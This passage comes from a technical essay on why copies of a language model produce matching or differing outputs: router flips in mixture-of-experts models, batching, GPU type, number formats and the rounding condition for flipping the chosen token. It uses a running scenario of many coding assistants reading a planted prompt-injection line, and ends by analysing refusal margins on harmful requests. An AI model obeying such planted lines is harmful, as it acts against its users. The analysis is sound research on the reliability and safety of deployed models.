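In 2024 Hayes and colleagues wrote that in many deployed models each expert had a limited number of places for tokens, which were filled in batch order. More recent research on serving generally describes routing differently. *XShare* (2026) defines standard routing as giving every token its $k$ highest-scoring experts, with no capacity limit, and *BASE* (2026) starts from a similar description. Together with Mixtral's code and the Thinking Machines Lab result, this suggests that servers for open-weight models now usually process every token. It is weaker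 evidence about closed models, whose providers may use other methods.

Competition between requests could return in another form. Although each token uses only a few experts, different tokens use different ones, and the GPU has to load the weights of every expert that any token needs. *XShare* reports that a batch of 32 tokens uses 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 uses 95%. Loading them takes most of the time during decoding, so several groups have proposed choosing experts for the batch as a whole:

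- *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token its top few experts whatever else is in the batch, and lets the rest depend on the other tokens.
- *XShare* selects a set of experts for the batch to share.
- *BASE* limits how many experts the GPU may fetch for each batch. Decoding time in its tests rose almost in proportion to that limit, between 4 and 32 experts.

On a server that adopted one of these methods, the words in one user's request could again change the experts that process another's.

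A related design, expert-choice routing, reverses the selection, so each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that refine a block of tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. Each expert picks from all the tokens visible in that pass. If a request is processed alone, its tokens therefore compete only with each other, but if a server pooled several requests, tokens from different requests would also compete.

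Other users' words could also have an indirect effect without any competition, because they determine how many tokens each expert receives. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) measured these counts on a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model and found that most experts received fewer than 200 tokens from a batch of 821. If a server chose each expert's kernel by its token count, two batches of the same size but with different texts could lead to different rounding. However, Cankaya's tests found no effect from the words in neighbouring requests.

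### Near-ties between experts

Even without a capacity limit, the batch can change a token's experts through rounding. In the example above, B scored 1.000 and C scored 0.999. Suppose a different batch size changes the rounding in an earlier layer and swaps these scores. The router then keeps A and C instead of A and B. If C's output is −1, the layer produces $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times (-1) = 0.46$ instead of 1.27, so a change of 0.001 in each of two scores changes the output by 0.81.

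The jump comes from the cut-off. If the layer used all three experts and weighted them by their scores, B's weight would fall slightly, C's would rise slightly, and the output would change by less than 0.001. A router flip, a change in the chosen experts caused by numerical noise, replaces one expert's entire contribution with another's. Ma and colleagues identify this discontinuity as the main difference in how mixture-of-experts and dense models respond to small errors.

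A flip in one layer can also cause flips in later layers. It changes the layer's output by more than the original rounding error did, and this larger change can reverse a near-tie in the next router that the rounding error alone would not have reversed. A model with dozens of layers makes dozens of these routing choices for each token. All copies of a model have the same router weights, so copies that read the same text tend to have near-ties at the same tokens.

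The effect of a flip depends on how many experts the model uses per token. If it uses many, a flip replaces only a small part of the output, because the expert at the cut-off has the lowest score of those chosen and therefore the smallest weight. ZAYA1-8B uses only one of 16 experts per token in each layer, so a flip replaces everything the experts contribute. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) say in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* that its router gives more decisive scores than the usual kind, which should make near-ties rarer. They also compute the router's softmax in float32. Small numerical differences could still change the chosen expert, because a more precise router cannot undo differences already present in its input.

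### Measurements between two engines

The best measurements of router flips come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Developers usually generate the answers with a fast inference engine, then process the same text with a separate training engine to calculate how to adjust the weights. Both engines load identical weights but use different kernels, so they round differently.

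Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared vLLM with Hugging Face Transformers on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, which routes each token to four experts in each of its 24 layers. They chose 24 positions in each of 250 generated texts and gave both engines the same preceding text. The engines selected different sets of experts in an average of 3.69 layers per position. They selected the same sets in all 24 layers at only 8.0% of the 6,000 positions.

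The disagreements cluster at certain positions. If they occurred independently at the same average rate, the engines would agree in all 24 layers at no more than about 2% of positions. The choice of experts may be more clear-cut for some tokens than for others, and a different choice in one layer may cause more differences in later layers.

Yu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two engines gave to each of the most likely next tokens. They measured differences in log-probability, which equal differences in logits apart from a constant at each position. A difference of 0.5 means that one engine's probability is about 1.65 times the other's. A dense model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, served as the control:

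| Positions compared | Standard deviation of the difference | Share of differences above 0.5 | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in all layers | 0.240 | 4.51% | 0.47% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in at least one layer | 0.343 | 10.35% | 1.62% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in seven or more layers | 0.457 | 18.48% | 3.73% |

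The largest single difference was 1.00 in the dense model and 10.47 in the mixture of experts. A difference of 10.47 corresponds to a factor of about 35,000 in probability. Large differences matter for greedy decoding because they can change which token ranks first even when the gap between the top two is wide.

The table does not prove that the flips caused the wider errors, because a position with unusually large rounding errors would tend to have both more flips and less accurate logits, even if the flips did no harm. Disagreement at the current position cannot explain the second row, where the engines chose identical experts but the spread was still three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that flips earlier in the text may be responsible, since their effects persist in the model's internal state. They could not test this, because the engines had chosen the same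 experts throughout the preceding text for only 0.25% of tokens. They call routing disagreement a major amplifier of the mismatch rather than its only source.

Ma and colleagues had already run an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. They used SGLang, another inference engine, to answer 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, and then passed the texts through the training engine Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts in the two engines, an average of about six routers per token, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

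They then forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen, without changing the rest of its arithmetic. They measured the gap between the engines' predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence fell from about 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. Fixing the routes removed more than four fifths of the excess over the dense model and made tokens with large discrepancies about ten times rarer. Because the method fixes the routes for the whole text, it prevents flips at earlier tokens as well as at the current one. Washbourne and colleagues use the same technique and call it the most important change specific to mixtures of experts for keeping their training stable.

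### Evidence from a single program

Router flips are probably less common on an ordinary server than in these figures, which compare a training engine with an inference engine. The two engines can differ in almost every kernel, and the training engine processes a finished text in one pass, while the inference engine generates it token by token. A change in batch size within one engine alters only some of the kernels.

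Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, used one program on one CPU and changed only the order of a single sum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sends each token to six experts, plus one that every token uses. Adding up the six outputs is a reduction with 720 possible orders. Swapping the first two terms makes no difference under the rounding scheme used, so only 360 orders are distinct. Zhu paused the model in its sixth layer, changed the order of this sum, and let the model continue under greedy decoding. For a Chinese prompt meaning "A friend phoned yesterday", 202 of the 360 orders led to a text about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else.

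In a wider test on 50 prompts, Zhu chose the order that disturbed the layer most. The text changed within 8 tokens for 12 of the prompts and within 32 tokens for 36.

Zhu also found that a difference between runs can persist without showing in the text. In one case, the altered run and the normal run chose the same next token but had stored different state for attention. When Zhu added this difference to a normal run, that run exactly matched the altered run's expert choices and text for the next seven steps. Stored differences can therefore outlast the token that produced them, as Yu and colleagues suspected.

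However, the effect depended on how the program rounded the sum. Zhu tried four rounding schemes, and the one that matched the program's normal behaviour gave the same experts and text in every order tested. Zhu therefore presents the results as proof that such changes can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. Some other systems split the experts between the GPU and the CPU, which adds another source of variation because, as *IsoMoE* (2026) notes, different hardware rounds intermediate results differently.

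*MoE Pretraining* reports that changing how work was divided between machines during training was enough to flip routers. The closest evidence for batch changes within one inference engine comes from Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which reports batch sensitivity in the mixture-of-experts models tested. Verma did not record which experts the models used, so router flips are a plausible but unproven cause of that sensitivity.

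## Which copies share the same rounding errors

Rounding can make copies fail independently only if each copy makes different errors. The server's hardware, software and current batch almost entirely determine these errors, so copies that run under the same conditions make the same ones.

### The conditions for identical results

Cankaya examined what an inspector would have to record to reproduce a model's outputs exactly, for example to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. For NVIDIA GPUs running kernels without atomic additions, the record must include the exact weights and the conditions Cankaya held fixed in the repeated runs: the GPU type, number format, software versions, division of work between GPUs, and batch size at every pass. If a server mixes prefill and decoding in one pass, the inspector also needs the phase and length of each request in that pass.

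Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the GPU's arithmetic on a CPU, including the order and rounding of every addition. For an attention block of Qwen3-4B with 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values from an A100 bit for bit, which shows that the rounding errors were not random.

Router flips are just as repeatable. Several mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6, gave bit-identical probabilities on repeated runs with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. So if rounding sends a token to a different expert in one copy, it will do the same in every copy under the same conditions.

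The batch size is the only condition on the inspector's record that normally changes while a server is running. The others stay the same until the operator changes something, so copies that share them form lasting groups.

### Copies in the same batch

Suppose 20 coding assistants with identical contexts read the planted line at the same moment, and one server processes them in a single batch. Because most kernels are position-invariant, identical requests get identical results. Let $x_i = x_j$, and let $P$ be the reordering that swaps them. Swapping two identical requests leaves the batch as it was, so $PX = X$ and

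$$F_n(X) = F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

Swapping results $i$ and $j$ therefore changes nothing either, so they must be equal. All 20 assistants get the same logits, though these may differ from the logits that one assistant would get alone. Under greedy decoding, all 20 then pick the same token, and they continue to do so for as long as they share a batch.

The exceptions are stream-K matrix multiplication, split-KV attention and ring all-reduce, which lack position invariance, so two identical requests can round differently in them. A capacity limit on experts would make identical requests differ more. The router would favor the same experts for all of them, so the first requests would fill those experts and leave no room for the last.

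Identical requests that share a seed can produce matching text even when tokens are sampled at random. *Break Step* (2026) sent 64 identical prompts to the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, running on vLLM at temperature 1 with one seed, and asked for 64 continuations of each. An older version of vLLM returned only 64 distinct texts out of 4,096, because every prompt got the same set. A newer version returned 166, and corresponding texts still had the same token at 97% of positions. The extra texts could come from rounding or from changes to the sampling code.

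### Copies in different batches

Batches of different sizes can produce the same rounding errors. During decoding, servers commonly prepare the GPU's work in advance for a few preset batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a batch of 31 gets one dummy token and runs as a batch of 32. As a result, many kernels do the same additions for both sizes.

Cankaya's tests are consistent with this. The sets of batch sizes that gave identical results were the same for every prompt of a given length. Such sets became rarer as the context grew, probably because longer contexts change how kernels divide the work.

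Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often two ways of processing the same text give bit-identical logits. They ran vLLM and SGLang in their default modes on one H200 GPU:

| Difference between the two runs | vLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 60% | 24% | 53% | 27% |
| Division of the prompt into chunks | 54% | 0% | 56% | 47% |
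| Text generated by the model or supplied as a prompt | 14% | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Prefix computed afresh or taken from the cache | 21% | 21% | 29% | 14% |

For Llama, a different batch left every logit unchanged more than half the time, but the batch test covered only the last position of each prompt. An assistant that writes 500 tokens passes through about 500 batches, and a difference in any of them can affect the rest of its text. The figures for cached prefixes come from only 14 pairs per column.

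### Cached prefixes

Copies of a model in the same product usually begin with the same system instruction, so a server can cache the instruction's keys and values and reuse them for every copy. The cached numbers include the rounding errors of the pass that produced them. If the server processes the instruction in a large batch at a busy time, every copy that reuses the result starts with the errors from that pass, even if it runs hours later in a much smaller batch.

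Each assistant then adds errors of its own, so the cache makes only some of their errors the same. New assistants start from the same cached errors until the server evicts those entries to free memory. The next request with that instruction recomputes the entries, perhaps in a batch of a different size, and later assistants start from the new errors.

Reuse stops at the first token where two contexts differ, because the keys and values of later tokens depend on everything before them. If the coding assistants read the planted line after their customers' own files, they can share the rounding errors in the system instruction's keys and values, but not those in the planted line's.

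Caching can also give copies different rounding errors. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so the batch size was always one. With the cache off, repeated runs matched token for token. Reusing a cached prefix changed how many tokens the model processed in one pass, which was enough to make outputs diverge. An assistant whose server has the instruction in its cache may therefore round differently from one whose server has to compute it.

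### GPU types

Cankaya ran one 1,134-token prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products. Repeated runs on the same product always matched, and so did some runs on different products. The seven fell into four groups:

- A100 cards, in two versions
- H100 cards, in two versions, and the H200
- the A40
- the L40S

Cankaya explains the groups by architecture, the generation of a chip's design. This does not quite fit, because the A40 and A100 both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also found differences within one architecture. It sent the same requests to a small model on an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, using a server designed to remove the effect of batch size, and the tokens still differed in about 58% of calls. The two cards have different numbers of cores, and NVIDIA does not guarantee that cuBLAS produces identical bits in that case.

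Different GPU types give different results because the software selects different kernels for each type and because the tensor cores of each generation round their intermediate totals differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe both causes and measure their combined effect in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, with greedy decoding, bfloat16 and a batch size of 32. They repeated each run with different seeds, which under greedy decoding changed only how the requests were batched.

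Runs on one type of GPU mostly made identical errors. The top-two gap was the same to the last bit at 95% to 99% of positions. Between types, the median change in the gap was 0.063, so more than half of the positions changed. The texts followed the same pattern:

| Comparison | Share with different texts |
|---|---|
| Pairs of runs on the same type of GPU | 0–25% of pairs |
| Runs on three types of GPU | 31–100% of problems |

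The second row counts a problem if any two of the three types disagree, which makes its figure higher relative to the first row's, so the top-two gap is a fairer comparison. Batches also vary more on a public server than in a benchmark with a steady batch size. Even so, most of the variation in these tests was between groups of copies rather than within them.

Some apparent hardware differences come from differences in input. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make GPU types seem to disagree on up to 37.6% of prompts when runs spanned two days. They fixed the date before taking their measurements.

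### Software, number format and division of work

Servers with the same GPUs can still fall into different groups. Some software uses autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran one such search, it chose the same version on all three GPU types for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape in nine, because slight variations in timing changed which of the nearly equal candidates was fastest. Two identical servers may therefore use different versions, and each keeps its choice until it tunes again.

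Restarting a model without deliberately changing anything seems to make little difference. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), separate launches of Llama 3.1 8B agreed on 385 of 388 items in one experiment and on all 11,900 in another.

The effect of a software update depends on whether it changes the kernels. Cankaya compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, on A100s. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 gave identical results, but between 11.8 and 12.1 the model's internal values changed by 1% to 5%. Changing the attention kernel can matter more. When Verma changed only this kernel within one inference engine, the output text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts.

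Dividing a model between GPUs doesn't necessarily change the rounding. The sums stay the same if each GPU holds complete layers and passes its output to the next. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical results. If the GPUs instead share the work within each layer, the number of GPUs changes how the all-reduce step groups the additions, which can change the rounding.

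Variation within a group also depends slightly on the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) reports that the top token's probability varied a little more on A100s than on L40S cards under the same settings.

Cankaya ranks number format as the largest influence, followed by the attention kernel, the GPU type, and then batch size and the division of work. The baseline for the measurements is the difference between an A100 and an H100. Changing the attention kernel as well as the GPU made the prefill difference 10.5 times as large. Switching between two methods of compressing weights to 4-bit integers made it 26.7 times as large, and changing the batch size made it 8% larger. Models compressed in different ways are not strictly copies, since their stored weights differ, but providers may offer them under one name.

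### One model on several hardware platforms

Companies also run the same model on chips from different makers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality on every platform, which is a looser standard than bit-for-bit identical results.

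The postmortem describes three faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. In one, Claude computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16 on TPUs, but the compiler converted some operations to float32 for speed. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and that token could be dropped from consideration. Anthropic had discovered in December 2024 that this occasionally happened at temperature zero, and had added a workaround.

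In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers rewrote the token-selection code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a compiler bug in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and later switched to an exact method. Bedrock and Vertex AI customers did not encounter the bug.

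A separate misconfiguration of TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. This too affected only Anthropic's own service.

The remaining fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. This kind of routing can keep a whole conversation within one group of servers.

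These faults were much larger than ordinary rounding differences, and Anthropic does not report how closely the platforms' logits match when everything works. But the faults do show that copies of a model can share errors with other copies on the same platform and not with copies on other platforms.

### How long each difference lasts

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model receive identical input on servers with two types of GPU, in batches of three different shapes. If nothing else differs and every kernel is position-invariant, the copies compute at most six different sets of logits for the next token, one for each combination of GPU type and batch shape. Only atomic additions can give every copy different rounding errors even when all the copies run under the same conditions.

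| Source of variation | Copies with the same errors | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | None reliably | One run of the kernel |
| Batch shape | Copies in the same batch, or in batches of the same shape on matching servers | One pass, though the errors remain in the request's stored keys and values |
| Place in the batch (stream-K, ring all-reduce, split-KV) | Copies whose places get the same grouping of additions | One pass |
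| Cached prefix | Copies that reuse the same cache entries | Until the server evicts them |
| Autotuned kernels | Copies on servers that chose the same kernels | Until the next tuning |
| Software version and attention kernel | Copies on servers with the same software | Until an update or a change of settings |
| Number of GPUs working on each layer | Copies on servers with the same division | Until the operator rearranges the servers |
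| Number format | Copies in the same format | As long as the provider offers that format |
| GPU type or other chip | Copies on the same type, and sometimes on close relatives | Until the operator replaces the hardware |
| Provider | Copies whose providers match in all of the above | Until the customer or the provider changes the arrangement |

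## When a rounding difference changes the chosen token

Copies of a model often compute slightly different logits when they run in different batches or on different hardware. Under greedy decoding, these differences affect the text only if they change which token has the highest logit. That depends on the size of the differences and the gap between the top two logits.

### The flip condition

Suppose a coding assistant has just read the planted line, and its two leading candidates for the next token are "Sending" and "Checking". When the server processes the request alone, their logits are 14.30 and 14.22, so the top-two gap is 0.08 and the assistant writes "Sending". In a batch of 32, rounding lowers the first logit by 0.05 to 14.25 and raises the second by 0.05 to 14.27, so the assistant writes "Checking". If rounding had raised both logits by 0.05, the gap would still be 0.08 and the assistant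 would still write "Sending".

In general, let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the two highest logits when the request runs alone, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the changes that batching causes. The original gap is $g = z_A - z_B$, and the new one is

$$g' = (z_A + e_A) - (z_B + e_B) = g + \delta, \qquad \text{where } \delta = e_A - e_B$$

The chosen token flips when $g + \delta < 0$, that is, when the change in the gap favours B and is larger than the gap. If $g + \delta$ is exactly zero, the choice depends on which token comes first in the vocabulary.

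A gap can be wide enough to rule out a flip. If batching changes no logit by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst case is that A falls by $\varepsilon$ while B rises by $\varepsilon$, so

$$|\delta| \le 2\varepsilon, \qquad \text{and no flip can occur if } g > 2\varepsilon$$

In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the safety margin is 0.10. The gap of 0.08 was within that margin, but changes of at most 0.05 per score could not have reversed a gap of 0.12. The same margin works for the rest of the vocabulary, because every other token starts at least as far behind as B. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a slightly tighter version for image classifiers, which also pick the highest of many scores. Whenever the top choice changes, the original gap is at most the change in the leader's score plus the largest change in any rival's score.

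Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two bfloat16 runs produced the same text until one chose "know" and the other chose "have". In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second.

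### Flip rates

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's top token. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small dense model, predict the next token in float16 at 32,640 positions in existing text. They ran each passage twice alone, the second time as a control, and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed on every token. Batching changed the top token at 62 positions, or 0.19%.

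The gap was below 0.05 at 1,405 positions, and changing the batch size flipped the chosen token at 62 of them (4.4%). It flipped none at the other 31,235 positions. The largest change in any gap was 0.086, so a flip at a gap between 0.05 and 0.086 was possible in principle, but large changes were rare and none reversed a gap in that range.

Rounding differences change the logits far more often than they change the chosen token. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models that answer each question by picking one option from a fixed list. When they increased the batch size from one to eight, only 7.2% of the smaller model's 2,400 questions and 2.6% of the larger model's kept bit-identical scores. The chosen option changed on eight questions (0.33%) for the smaller model and 15 (0.62%) for the larger one.

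Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compare their result with flip rates of 0.3% to 1.3% from earlier work. These come from Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, who studied five dense models writing answers in bfloat16. They compared the same request in batches of different sizes with a reference run on batch-invariant kernels. They counted only positions before the two texts first differed, because after that point the model is continuing a different text and a mismatch no longer shows the effect of rounding. MATH500 and GSM8K are sets of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of programming tasks:

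| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | Flips in which the other run's token ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36% | 0.45% | 0.59% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48% | 0.32% | 0.51% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 0.86% | 1.27% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 0.61% | 0.84% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.16% | 1.02% | 1.09% | 69.7% |

Most of these batches contained copies of one prompt. When Chu and colleagues mixed different prompts in a batch, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 was 0.53%, close to the original 0.48%.

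### Number format

The number format explains much of the difference between 0.19% and these higher rates. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in three formats on an L4, an NVIDIA GPU:

| Format | Smallest non-zero change in the gap | 99.9th percentile of changes | Flips in 32,640 steps | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 | 0% |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 | 0.14% |
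| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 | 0.98% |

The float16 count is 45 in this test, which ran on an L4 GPU, and 62 in the first test, apparently because the first test ran on an older GPU, the T4. The typical change was almost the same size on both GPUs, but the largest was 0.133 on the L4 and 0.086 on the T4.

The number of mantissa bits determines the smallest changes. Bfloat16 has three fewer than float16, so its representable numbers are $2^3 = 8$ times as far apart. Float16 has 13 fewer than float32, so its numbers are $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ times as far apart. The measured ratios were 8.00 and 8,192. The spacings in the table are those for numbers between 8 and 16, so the model's leading logits were probably about that large.

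In both 16-bit formats, 99.9% of the changes were no larger than six of these spacings. About half of the gaps did not change, because the underlying error was too small to affect the final rounded values. Such coarse rounding also turns near-ties into exact ties. In bfloat16, two logits between 8 and 16 are either equal or at least 0.0625 apart, so a change of one spacing can determine which is larger.

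Float32 makes flips rarer in long answers but does not eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, the model's text differed between at least two of the combinations on more than 90% of the problems. In float32, it differed on 2.2%, and the texts usually diverged much later.

### The size of the noise

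Almost nothing that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested, apart from the number format, had much effect on the size of the noise. Its standard deviation varied by only 3% between batch sizes of 2 and 64. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, including the number of flips, which suggests that the kernels added the numbers in the same order for all three. A token's position in the text made a difference of about 5%.

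They also tested measures of the model's internal state and of its uncertainty. For each measure, they compared the noise in the 10% of steps with the highest values to the noise in the 10% with the lowest, and the ratios ranged from 0.72 to 1.23. If anything, the noise was slightly smaller when the model was uncertain. Uncertain steps are therefore vulnerable because their gaps are small, not because rounding disturbs them more.

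The size of the noise depends on the model. At each step, Chu and colleagues recorded the largest change among the 50 highest logits. For Llama-3.2-1B, the median of these values was 0.25 and the maximum was 0.52. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 1.66 and the maximum was 4.21. A safety margin of twice the maximum would be about 1 for Llama and 8.4 for Qwen. This is often larger than necessary, because a change that raises or lowers both leading logits by the same amount does not affect the gap between them.

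Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty set their margin at twice the 99.9th percentile of changes in the gap. They double it because the leading token's logit can fall while the runner-up's rises. But a change in the gap already includes both movements, so the percentile alone would be enough for 99.9% of steps. Doubling is appropriate when the bound is on changes in single logits, as in Chu and colleagues' measurements.

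### Shapes without noise

For some combinations of text length and batch size, the noise disappeared completely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B in bfloat16 on the L4 and recorded the share of steps at which batching changed the gap:

| Batch size | 256 tokens per sequence | 288 tokens | 320 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
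| 8 | 53.8% | 56.2% | 54.1% | 53.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 54.8% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 32 | 54.8% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They call this accidental batch invariance. The software probably used kernels that add numbers in the same order for the single sequence and for the batch. The total number of tokens does not predict when this happens. Eight sequences of 512 tokens (4,096 in total) showed no noise, while 16 sequences of 384 tokens (6,144 in total) did. This fits Cankaya's finding that cuBLAS chooses kernels without an obvious pattern.

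Someone who tested this model only on 512-token sequences would conclude that batching had no effect, so a flip rate means little without the batch size and sequence length. The zero flip rates were measured during prefill and can't be assumed to hold when a server is generating answers, because decoding involves different shapes. The noise seems similar in both phases. In the one model for which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared them, the 99.9th percentile was 0.25 in each.

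They also found no noise on an Apple computer, where the same pass gave bit-identical results at three model widths and in both 16-bit formats. Like the zeros in the table, this shows that batch-dependent rounding comes from the choice of kernels and is not inherent to floating-point numbers.

### From one step to a whole answer

A small chance of a flip at each step can become a large chance over a long answer. If every step had the same probability $p$ of a flip, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in $n$ tokens would be

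$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.0019$, this probability is 17% for 100 tokens and 85% for 1,000. At 0.3% per step, the low end of Chu and colleagues' range, it is 95% for 1,000 tokens.

The rate does not seem to rise as the text gets longer. Chu and colleagues found that errors in the stored keys and values stayed level until the first flip, then jumped because the two runs had produced different tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the errors grew by a factor of about 40.

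But a flip is not equally likely at every step. Flips occur at near-ties, which are more common in some texts than others. Suppose half of all answers had a flip rate of 0.38% per token and the other half had no near-ties. The average rate would still be 0.19%, but only 49% of 1,000-token answers would contain a flip, instead of 85%, because many of the flips would fall in answers that already had one.

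Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also measured whole answers. They had a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answer 256 GSM8K questions in bfloat16, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The texts differed for 53.8% of the questions. (Training the model to widen its gaps lowered this to 38.1%.)

This figure is not directly comparable with the 85%, which was calculated assuming a lower flip rate and much longer answers. The GSM8K answers averaged 119 tokens, and batching changed the top token at 197 of about 30,000 steps, or 0.65%. From these numbers, the formula gives about 54% of answers differing, almost exactly the observed share. So the unequal spread of near-ties had little effect on the share of answers that differed here, perhaps because the answers were short and similar in style.

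The formula fails badly for many copies that receive the same prompt. If each step in Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test had carried an independent 0.19% chance of a flip, about 176 of the 1,000 runs would have diverged within the first 102 tokens. None did, because the copies had the same wide gaps for 102 tokens and then reached the same near-tie.

Even at such a near-tie, the copies do not flip independently, because copies running under the same conditions have the same $\delta$. If the coding assistants run in three batch shapes on otherwise identical servers, and only one shape gives a $\delta$ below $-g$, all the assistants in that shape write "Checking" and all the others write "Sending".

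### Confident choices

At most steps, the top two tokens are not close to tied. In the GSM8K test, half of all steps had a gap above 6.25, so the leading token was more than 500 times as probable as the runner-up. Where the token flipped, the median gap was 0.125 and the largest was 0.5, at which the leader was 1.65 times as probable. If a planted line gives "Sending" a lead of 5, noise of this size will not change the token for any copy.

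Deliberate sampling can select the runner-up even when the top token has a clear lead. With a lead of 5 and temperature 1, the runner-up's probability is about 0.7%, so about seven of 1,000 copies would pick it. Rounding would not change any copy's choice at that lead. It can make copies choose differently only when the top tokens are nearly tied, so it would not prevent a harmful choice that the model strongly favors.

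There are exceptions, mainly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In about 10% of its flips, the token from the other run was not even among the 50 highest-scoring candidates, so these cannot have been near-ties. Chu and colleagues also tried to remove flips by recomputing every step whose gap fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 8, 97.5% of this model's answers matched the reference, and all matched only when the threshold was 16. If flips at unchecked steps caused the remaining mismatches, as Chu and colleagues believe, some occurred at gaps of 8 or more, where the leading token was at least about 3,000 times as probable as the next. Gaps that large are not near-ties, although they describe the model as having a wider zone of near-ties. The cause of such large changes remains unclear.

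Mixture-of-experts models may also be less predictable, because a change in which experts the router picks can shift the logits much further than ordinary rounding does. A gap of the same size between the top two logits is therefore probably less likely to keep the chosen token from changing in these models than in dense ones.

### The gap before a refusal

For a harmful request, the first token often indicates whether the model will refuse. Many refusals open with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", while compliant answers tend to open with words such as "Sure" or "Here". The top-two gap can be misleading here because both tokens may begin refusals, in which case a flip would change only the wording. A better measure compares the combined probability of all refusal openings with that of the alternatives. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced such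 a measure, the log-odds that the first token is a refusal opening, and found that it separated harmful from harmless requests in Gemma 2B.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, use a similar margin for models that take spoken requests. With $R$ as the set of refusal openings and $C$ as the set of compliance openings,

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}$$

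If each set contained a single token, $G$ would be the ordinary difference between their logits. For harmful requests, the average margin was between 2.97 and 13.12 in the five models:

| Model | Average margin | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | 68% |
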